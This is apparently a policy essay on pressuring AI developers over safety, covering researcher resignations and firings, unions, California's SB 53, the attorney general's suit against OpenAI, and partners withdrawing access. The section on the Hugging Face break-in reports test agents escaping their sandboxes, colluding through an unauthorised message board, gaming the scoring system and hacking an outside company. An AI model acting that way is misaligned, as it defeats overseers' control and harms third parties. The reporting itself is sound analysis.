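AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that employees earn, or *vest*, over several years. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $8 million, vesting evenly over four years, and resigns after one year. The researcher keeps $2 million and gives up $6 million. A rival developer can replace the lost shares with its own, but a university or a charity usually can't. Resigning therefore costs a researcher far less if they join a competitor than if they leave the race.

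Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents also allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement that included a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press exposed them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

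Anthropic had used such promises too, though less harshly. *Habryka's Shortform Feed* quotes a company statement saying it had routinely put them in severance agreements but had never made vested shares depend on them. Anthropic had begun removing the terms, and said it would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), still lists having to stay silent to keep vested shares among the pressures on people who leave. Some of the eight left because they feared losing control of the technology, while others objected to military work or thought they could do their research better elsewhere. With such varied reasons, an employer can't easily tell from a resignation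 that its safeguards are the problem.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Employees who stay and speak up may lose their jobs anyway. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people. It said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The case included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

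Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time, when OpenAI encouraged safety staff to consult independent experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure which conduct the company would punish.

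OpenAI responded the next day that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites CNBC. Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken.

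Both accounts involve contact with outside experts, and the dispute is largely about whether the researchers broke a rule or followed established custom. OpenAI might have had a real rule and still enforced it more strictly against people whose views it found inconvenient, but neither side has published proof of this. OpenAI does have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

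The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is right. Staff who don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator will say less, which makes the developer less likely to be caught cutting corners. Whistleblowers who go to the authorities have some legal protection, but much of the contact that the three researchers defended was ordinary technical collaboration.

### Quitting or staying to organise

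In late 2026, people worried about AI argued over whether employees who share their fears should resign. The writer Scott Alexander started the dispute with *Against SURA*, which attacks the view that companies, countries and individuals should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under his definition of this view, employees who take the danger seriously should quit even if they work on safety, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

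Alexander supports a worldwide pause but thinks it will probably not happen. Without one, he argues, much of the remaining hope lies with careful people inside the leading companies, who could use any lead over less careful rivals to make their models safer. Resigning to make a pause more likely would weaken this fallback, and he doubts it would work.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause is unlikely enough for the fallback to matter, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects a reasonable number of public resignations to help either way, and thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that a plan for the well-meaning companies to build dangerous AI first is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race.

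Much of the disagreement is about how much influence employees have if they stay. The former employees in the New York Magazine interviews complained that managers listened and promised changes but made none. A researcher in that position loses little influence by leaving, but someone who can block an unsafe release loses a great deal. Coxon's example suggests that some resignations can also get far more public attention than others.

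Employees who stay can also organise and press their demands without first giving up their jobs. Unlike resignations, a strike would slow the offender without handing its researchers to a rival, and the strikers could return to work once the company restored its safeguards. A strike, or a credible threat of one, could also come with a precise demand. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited pause in which a company stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to safety or products, and resumes if nobody else follows. Employees could ask for such a pause more easily than they could ask their employer to close.

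Some AI employees have begun to organise. Google DeepMind employees in the UK voted to unionise, which the newsletter Obsolete called a first for a frontier AI company. At OpenAI, 394 people signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, according to Korbak and colleagues. But signing a petition doesn't commit anyone to stop work, and far more OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, when the company was much smaller.

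A union would need support from people who don't share the activists' fears. One commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* points out that workers often act to make their own jobs safer, but much less often to prevent harms like pollution that fall mainly on others. American labour law also protects collective action over pay and working conditions more clearly than action over what a company builds. If concerned researchers gather at the most careful developer, a union will be strong there but may never form at the most careless one. A strike at the careful company alone would help its careless rival, so the organisers would need members across the industry.

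Anyone hoping to recruit these employees may not have long. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with two labour organisers, says in its introduction that tech workers have recently lost much of their power, especially because of AI. AI researchers still have more power than most, but Obsolete argues that they will lose it if they automate their own work. A developer whose models can do most of its research will have much less to fear from a strike, and cutting corners may be most dangerous at that stage.

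## Reporting OpenAI to the State of California

A developer that can do without most of its researchers still has to obey the law, and a state can impose targeted punishments such as fines and court orders. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a break-in by its AI agents.

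### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, the danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

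| Subject | What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including from models it uses only internally, and follow what it has published | Review at least once a year |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification for any material change | Within 30 days of the change |
| New models | Publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk | By the time of release |
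| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the same office | Within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

A large developer must not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

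SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection does not cover conversations with an outside evaluator. An engineer who doesn't do this kind of risk work would have to rely on more general laws. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

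The law sets no minimum level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow that framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks while leaving the methods to the companies, which have most of the expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

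### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came about a month after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required further safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

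OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It gave the same reading in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability, so OpenAI concluded that the safeguards did not apply.

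OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

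OpenAI took some precautions when it released the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed full access for software developers who might automate its use at scale, and limited its riskiest uses to vetted security professionals. These measures limit misuse by customers, but the disputed safeguards were meant to guard against misbehaviour by the model itself.

The Midas Project's strongest point is about timing. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, so OpenAI could easily have narrowed the requirement openly. It is hard to tell a clarification from an exception when it first appears in the document introducing the model it excuses. Even so, a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong, or that the model was more autonomous than OpenAI's tests suggested. The two sides might also dispute which promises are binding,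 since OpenAI now relies on its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. That appears to be its latest public statement on the allegation. The Midas Project had found the alleged breach unusually quickly, within days, by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, but it had no power to make the state act.

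### The break-in at Hugging Face

The state did go to court over an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in isolated computing environments when agents running on those models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, an early and brief version of the work embedded evaluators would do. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

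About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

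SB 53 was of little use here because the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents can attack another company for days without meeting any of these criteria. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

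There was a second possible breach. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which would have required safeguards during development. OpenAI did not confirm that level for any model until Astra.

Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

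### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta went further in California, where he announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November.

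California Attorney General Bonta makes three main accusations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. First, he says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Second, he says OpenAI misled customers and the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. Third, he says it obstructed his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

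OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but the gap between the two figures supports the second accusation more directly than the first, because it concerns what the company told the public.

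The complaint's caption cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. These laws do not require Bonta to show that 50 people were hurt or that OpenAI broke its framework. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

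OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint of unequal treatment has some merit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But other companies' lapses do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own.

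On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court appears to have made no significant ruling by early December, and Bonta's accusations remain unproven.

### What the penalties are worth

SB 53's fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million a year, and about 26 minutes for a company with $20 billion a year.

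OpenAI has not said how much it gained by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex when it did, but suppose that skipping some safeguards lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million in profit. If the developer has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty must be at least $100 million to deter it, which would take 100 violations at the maximum rate. That assumes immediate payment. If the case instead takes two years, and the developer gives each two-month period 0.9 times the weight of the one before, it would count a dollar of penalty as only 28 cents, and the penalty would have to be about $350 million.

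A two-year wait would not be surprising. Four months passed between the break-in and the lawsuit, and a contested case of this size can last for years. Nine months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, there had been no public enforcement over it, and OpenAI was selling a later generation of models.

The possible fines in Bonta's suit depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each Californian OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the maximum would be $5 billion.

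Taking away the profits from an offence matches the penalty to the offender's gain, but that is not enough if the offender sometimes keeps them. In the example, a developer that loses its $50 million only half the time still gains $25 million on average.

The court order may therefore matter more than the money. A judge could forbid certain experiments until OpenAI had a secure place to run them, and the delay might cost OpenAI far more than any likely fine. Such an order would work like the gentler version of penance. Because it could end once OpenAI fixed the problem, the company would have a reason to fix it quickly.

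Bonta also has good reason to carry out the threat. Enforcement is his job, taxpayers bear the legal costs, and an elected official can gain support by suing an unpopular company. It is harder to say what the suit has changed so far. OpenAI had already tightened its testing environments and added monitoring by August, before Bonta announced his investigation, so those measures owe more to the embarrassment of the break-in than to the suit.

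### Why a rival might keep quiet

A watchdog group made the first accusation and a state brought the second. No competing developer visibly took part in either, and it is unclear whether any developer has ever reported another to the authorities over safety. A private tip might never become public, particularly when the attorney general's office won't confirm an investigation.

Building a legal case takes lawyers and managers away from other work, and every other competitor shares the benefit if the offender reforms. That is one reason to hold back, but probably not the main one, because passing on information takes much less work. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents.

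A rival's own record is a bigger obstacle to reporting OpenAI. Anthropic has reported incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If Anthropic asked the state to investigate OpenAI's escapes, OpenAI could ask it to investigate Anthropic's. Each company may then overlook the other's lapses to avoid scrutiny of its own. The developer with the cleanest record has the least to fear from a complaint in return, but no developer can be sure its record is the cleanest while the others disclose only some of their incidents.

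Officials may also doubt a competitor's motives. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with it, because it did not see how the suit served the public interest (Mathew (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). ArcaMax reported that OpenAI later asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general to investigate "anti-competitive" and "improper" behaviour by Musk and his associates. These disputes concerned control of OpenAI and competition with it, not safeguards. They show that AI companies will call in the state when they see an advantage, so officials could easily dismiss a safety complaint as another commercial manoeuvre.

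### The charge of regulatory capture

The broader form of this suspicion is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A developer that already runs expensive tests loses little if the law makes everyone run them, while a smaller competitor may be unable to afford them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear. On this view, a developer that reports a rival is using public officials to gain an advantage it couldn't win in the market, and the public ends up with fewer and more expensive products.

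OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 fits the theory fairly well. After the break-in it had to improve its safeguards anyway, and stricter rules would make its competitors spend money too. But those rules would also bind OpenAI and give Bonta more ways to punish it. The usual reply to the objection is that a company that asks for common rules must also follow them, and will suffer if it has misjudged its own conduct.

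Common rules can still be unfair if one company chooses them to match what it already does. That objection is much weaker when a developer asks the state to enforce SB 53 as it stands. If Anthropic reported OpenAI for breaking OpenAI's framework, the state would judge OpenAI by promises OpenAI had written. Anthropic could not use the complaint to impose its own methods, and the state could judge Anthropic by Anthropic's framework too. The law's revenue threshold also spares young companies most of the duties, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists advocacy groups, not developers, as the bill's sponsors.

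The same feature makes SB 53 a weak guard against careless development. A company that promises little is less likely to break a promise, and each penalty for a broken promise gives other companies a reason to write vaguer ones. Johnston told Nolan that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. According to the Carnegie report, how much detail California should expect in a framework is one of the main unsettled questions. If the state accepts vague frameworks, developers will have less to fear from a complaint than OpenAI did in February, when the Midas Project could at least point to a particular requirement.

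### Racing back under SB 53

SB 53 has no general exception for retaliation, so it also applies to a developer that lowers its safeguards in response to another developer's offence. If the developer's framework still requires those safeguards, dropping them breaks the law. If the developer rewrites the framework first, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's competitor clause already promises a public acknowledgement, but SB 53 requires disclosure even from companies that have made no such promise. A third developer could then read why the safeguards had changed, and would be less likely to mistake a reprisal for a new offence.

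In the two-developer example, a legal penalty can also deter retaliation without deterring the developer that cuts corners first. At *d* = 3, a developer gains 3 by racing alone, while its victim gains only 1 by racing back. If any developer that races can expect to pay a penalty of 2 per round, the first developer still gains 1 by cutting corners, but the victim would lose 1 by retaliating. The public is still safer than in an all-out race, since only one developer is racing, but the careful developer bears the loss.

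An expected penalty above 3 would deter the first developer even if its rival did nothing. At *d* = 5, where the threat of racing back was already not credible, an expected penalty above 1 is enough. Replacing retaliation with legal penalties therefore loses nothing where the danger is greatest, and even modest enforcement could do some good.

Those figures assume that racing breaks a promise the state can enforce. A developer can avoid the penalty by weakening its framework before it weakens its safeguards, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, it may have been working under the new rules for a month before anyone outside reads them. It can also race faster by buying more computing power and hiring more researchers, which SB 53 does not restrict.

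## Cutting off access, contracts and partnerships

A business partner can usually stop dealing with a developer without first proving a case in court, which a state has to do before it can penalise the developer. Developers rely on other companies for computing power, chips, distribution and revenue, and some smaller AI companies build their products on a larger developer's models. Any of these partners could insist on careful practice as a condition of doing business.

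### What each partner could take away

How much a withdrawal hurts a developer depends largely on how long it needs to find a replacement. In the earlier example, only a penalty of at least $100 million deterred a developer from skipping safeguards. If losing a partner costs that developer $20 million a month, the threat works only when finding a replacement takes at least five months. The times below are rough judgements.

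| Who withdraws | What the developer loses | How soon it could replace this |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | A rival's model, used in its products or as a yardstick for its own | Days or weeks, since several companies sell similar models |
| Cloud company | Computing power to train models and serve customers | Months or longer, but less if it already uses several clouds |
| Chip maker | New chips, though the ones it has keep working | Years, if it must design its own |
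| Distributor | Sales through one outlet | Weeks, if it can sell directly |
| Large customer | Revenue and reputation | Depends on demand elsewhere |
| Research partner | Shared findings about threats and flaws | Perhaps never, but sales may not suffer |

Cloud and chip companies could do the most damage by cutting a developer off, but they also have the most to lose. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029, according to The State of AI. SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year by cutting Anthropic off, so it has a strong reason to leave the punishment to others. Anthropic could also turn to other suppliers, since AlgeriaTech reports that Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds too.

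SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Google, which develops its own models, both supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it. A developer that rents computing power to a rival can hurt it by cutting off access, which other developers cannot do, whether or not it is the more careful of the two. In 2025 an Anthropic researcher called xAI reckless, and xAI's parent company could now cut off some of the computing power Anthropic rents.

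### Windsurf and OpenAI lose access to Claude

Anthropic withdrew access to its models twice in the middle of 2025, first from Windsurf, a programming tool that offered models from several developers. In early June, days after news broke that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic removed most of Windsurf's capacity to run three Claude models, with less than a week's notice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf stopped offering those models directly to free and trial users, who now needed their own Anthropic accounts. It offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute at a quarter off the usual price, and complained that it had always been willing to pay for Claude.

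According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude was OpenAI's reported takeover of the company, and that it would be strange for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with Claude. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The American Bazaar noted that three competing programming tools seemed to have direct access to Anthropic's newest models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Even if computing power was short, Anthropic could choose which customers to limit.

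On 1 August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers to reverse-engineer Claude or use it to develop competing products. According to The Decoder, citing a report in Wired, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on programming, creative writing and prompts about subjects such as self-harm.

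OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and helped improve safety. It called the decision disappointing because its own models remained available to Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI could have cut off Anthropic's access in return, but it did not threaten to do so in its statement.

Anthropic said OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Without this exception, the two companies would have had more trouble finding flaws in each other's models, and the withdrawal would have added to the shared danger. The exception also covers some of what OpenAI said it had been doing, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI lost.

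Anthropic objected to supplying a competitor in the first case and to a breach of contract in the second, so neither withdrawal was a penalty for poor safety. Both cases show that a developer can cut off another company within days, without a court or a regulator. But this power is greatest over companies like Windsurf, which sell a product that depends on someone else's model. OpenAI was less dependent because it had its own programming models. The developers whose carelessness could do the most harm generally have the strongest models, so they have the least need for a rival's.

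Both decisions also suited Anthropic commercially. They don't show that Anthropic or anyone else would give up revenue for safety by refusing to serve a careless company that was not a competitor.

### A contract that xAI lost for a few weeks

The closest thing to a safety penalty in this period involved xAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the US government. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, GSA staff had to remove the chatbot from a planned agreement shortly before the announcement. The official reason is unclear, but Futurism reports that two employees told Wired they blamed the posts. GSA told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that the pace of approvals depended partly on its evaluation standards.

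The setback did not last. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could use Grok for 42 cents each. FedScoop reported that the offer ran for 18 months, the longest term of any such agreement at that point. xAI had published its first model card and safety framework in August, but it is unclear whether GSA had asked for them. The Pentagon had already awarded xAI a $200 million contract within days of the posts, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Gives Musk’s Antisemitic AI Massive Contract*.

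Even if the employees were right, the GSA was reacting to an embarrassing public failure, and missing safety tests may have played no part. Microsoft warned its customers about Grok 4 but kept selling it. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of what the models could do rather than any lapse by Anthropic. No supplier, distributor or large customer appears to have publicly dropped a developer for doing too little safety testing.

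### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

In the harshest exclusion of an AI developer so far, the US government punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. Anthropic had supplied the US military since June 2024, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Months of negotiation failed, and Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had historically reserved for US adversaries.

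Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government. A customer that dislikes a product normally just stops buying it, but these orders also tried to make other customers leave. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If so, nearly all the damage came from losing other customers.

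Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts disagreed:

- **San Francisco, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, the order to contractors and the government-wide ban. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk noted.
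- **Washington, 25 September.** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

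The two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of military contracts but do not let it order its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

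The majority had a point about reliability, since an army cannot depend on a tool that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation. The army is entitled to buy a different one. But a developer that knows it may also lose other customers over a refusal has a strong reason to drop its restrictions, including those that protect the public.

### What rival suppliers and consumers did

On the same Friday, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry*. By his account, OpenAI had kept limits much like those over which Anthropic had lost its contract. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their technology on classified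 networks for "lawful operational use", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The Next Web interpreted the deals as a warning that the Pentagon would replace any supplier that set limits with one that did not.

Replacing Claude still took time. Days after the ban, CBS News reported that the military was using it in operations connected with the conflict with Iran, according to The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026). By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the military for some months but could not stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted, because so many other companies were willing to sell.

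Consumers sided with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US on the Saturday after the contract ended, and that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% that day. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users called for a boycott over OpenAI's deal. OpenAI revised the deal within days.

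This penalty probably influenced OpenAI, and users could easily impose it by switching chatbots. But they were responding to a highly public quarrel over war and surveillance, and a missing test report is unlikely to provoke as much anger. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) also cautioned that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

### When competitors refuse together

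The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other developers were willing to sell to it. A careless developer could likewise replace one cloud company or model supplier with another, unless all of them refused to deal with it. In the United States, an agreement among those companies to refuse may be illegal.

A single company may usually choose its partners, although a monopolist has less freedom. Competitors who agree to shun another company are engaging in a *group boycott*, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas utilities would not supply gas for its burners because they lacked an industry association's seal of approval, and alleged that the tests for the seal were not objective. The Supreme Court held that such an arrangement, if proved, was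 illegal even without evidence of wider harm to the market.

Courts have since reserved this automatic condemnation mainly for boycotts in which powerful companies deny a competitor something it needs to compete. An agreement among the largest cloud companies to deny a developer computing power could easily fit that description. In other cases, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, but public safety arguments "do not fare well" there either, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and getting individual advice from them often takes months.

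AI companies already limit much milder cooperation for fear of the law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, shares some information about security. One threat to its members is *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The Forum's executive director testified that members had been cautious in discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They are unlikely to plan the punishment of an American competitor when they avoid planning a common defence against Chinese copying.

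The law does allow partners to act separately. Each distributor could independently decide not to sell any model that lacks a system card, and publish that rule. But a distributor that did this alone would lose sales to the others, which is why an agreement would be useful.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to relax these restrictions. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including theft by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also exempt agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, development or training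 of AI, as long as the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing.

The bill therefore covers more than the sharing of threat information, but it never mentions sanctions. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists boycotts among the conduct the bill "explicitly prohibits". The bill's text is narrower, because it states that the first exemption does not permit boycotting but includes no such statement about the second.

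That gap might protect some joint punishments. If several developers agreed not to sell their models to a careless company, they could argue that they were limiting the use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. The argument would face three obstacles:

1. The companies would have to prove that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. That is hard to show when the target competes with them.
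2. The careless conduct would have to create one of the six risks. A missing system card would not be enough on its own.
3. Even if they proved all this, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop them if the boycott was likely to increase the risks overall.

A company considering a boycott would be unwise to rely on this reading until a court has endorsed it. The second exemption more clearly protects an agreement among developers to restrain themselves, such as the coordinated slowdown several of them discussed in the autumn.

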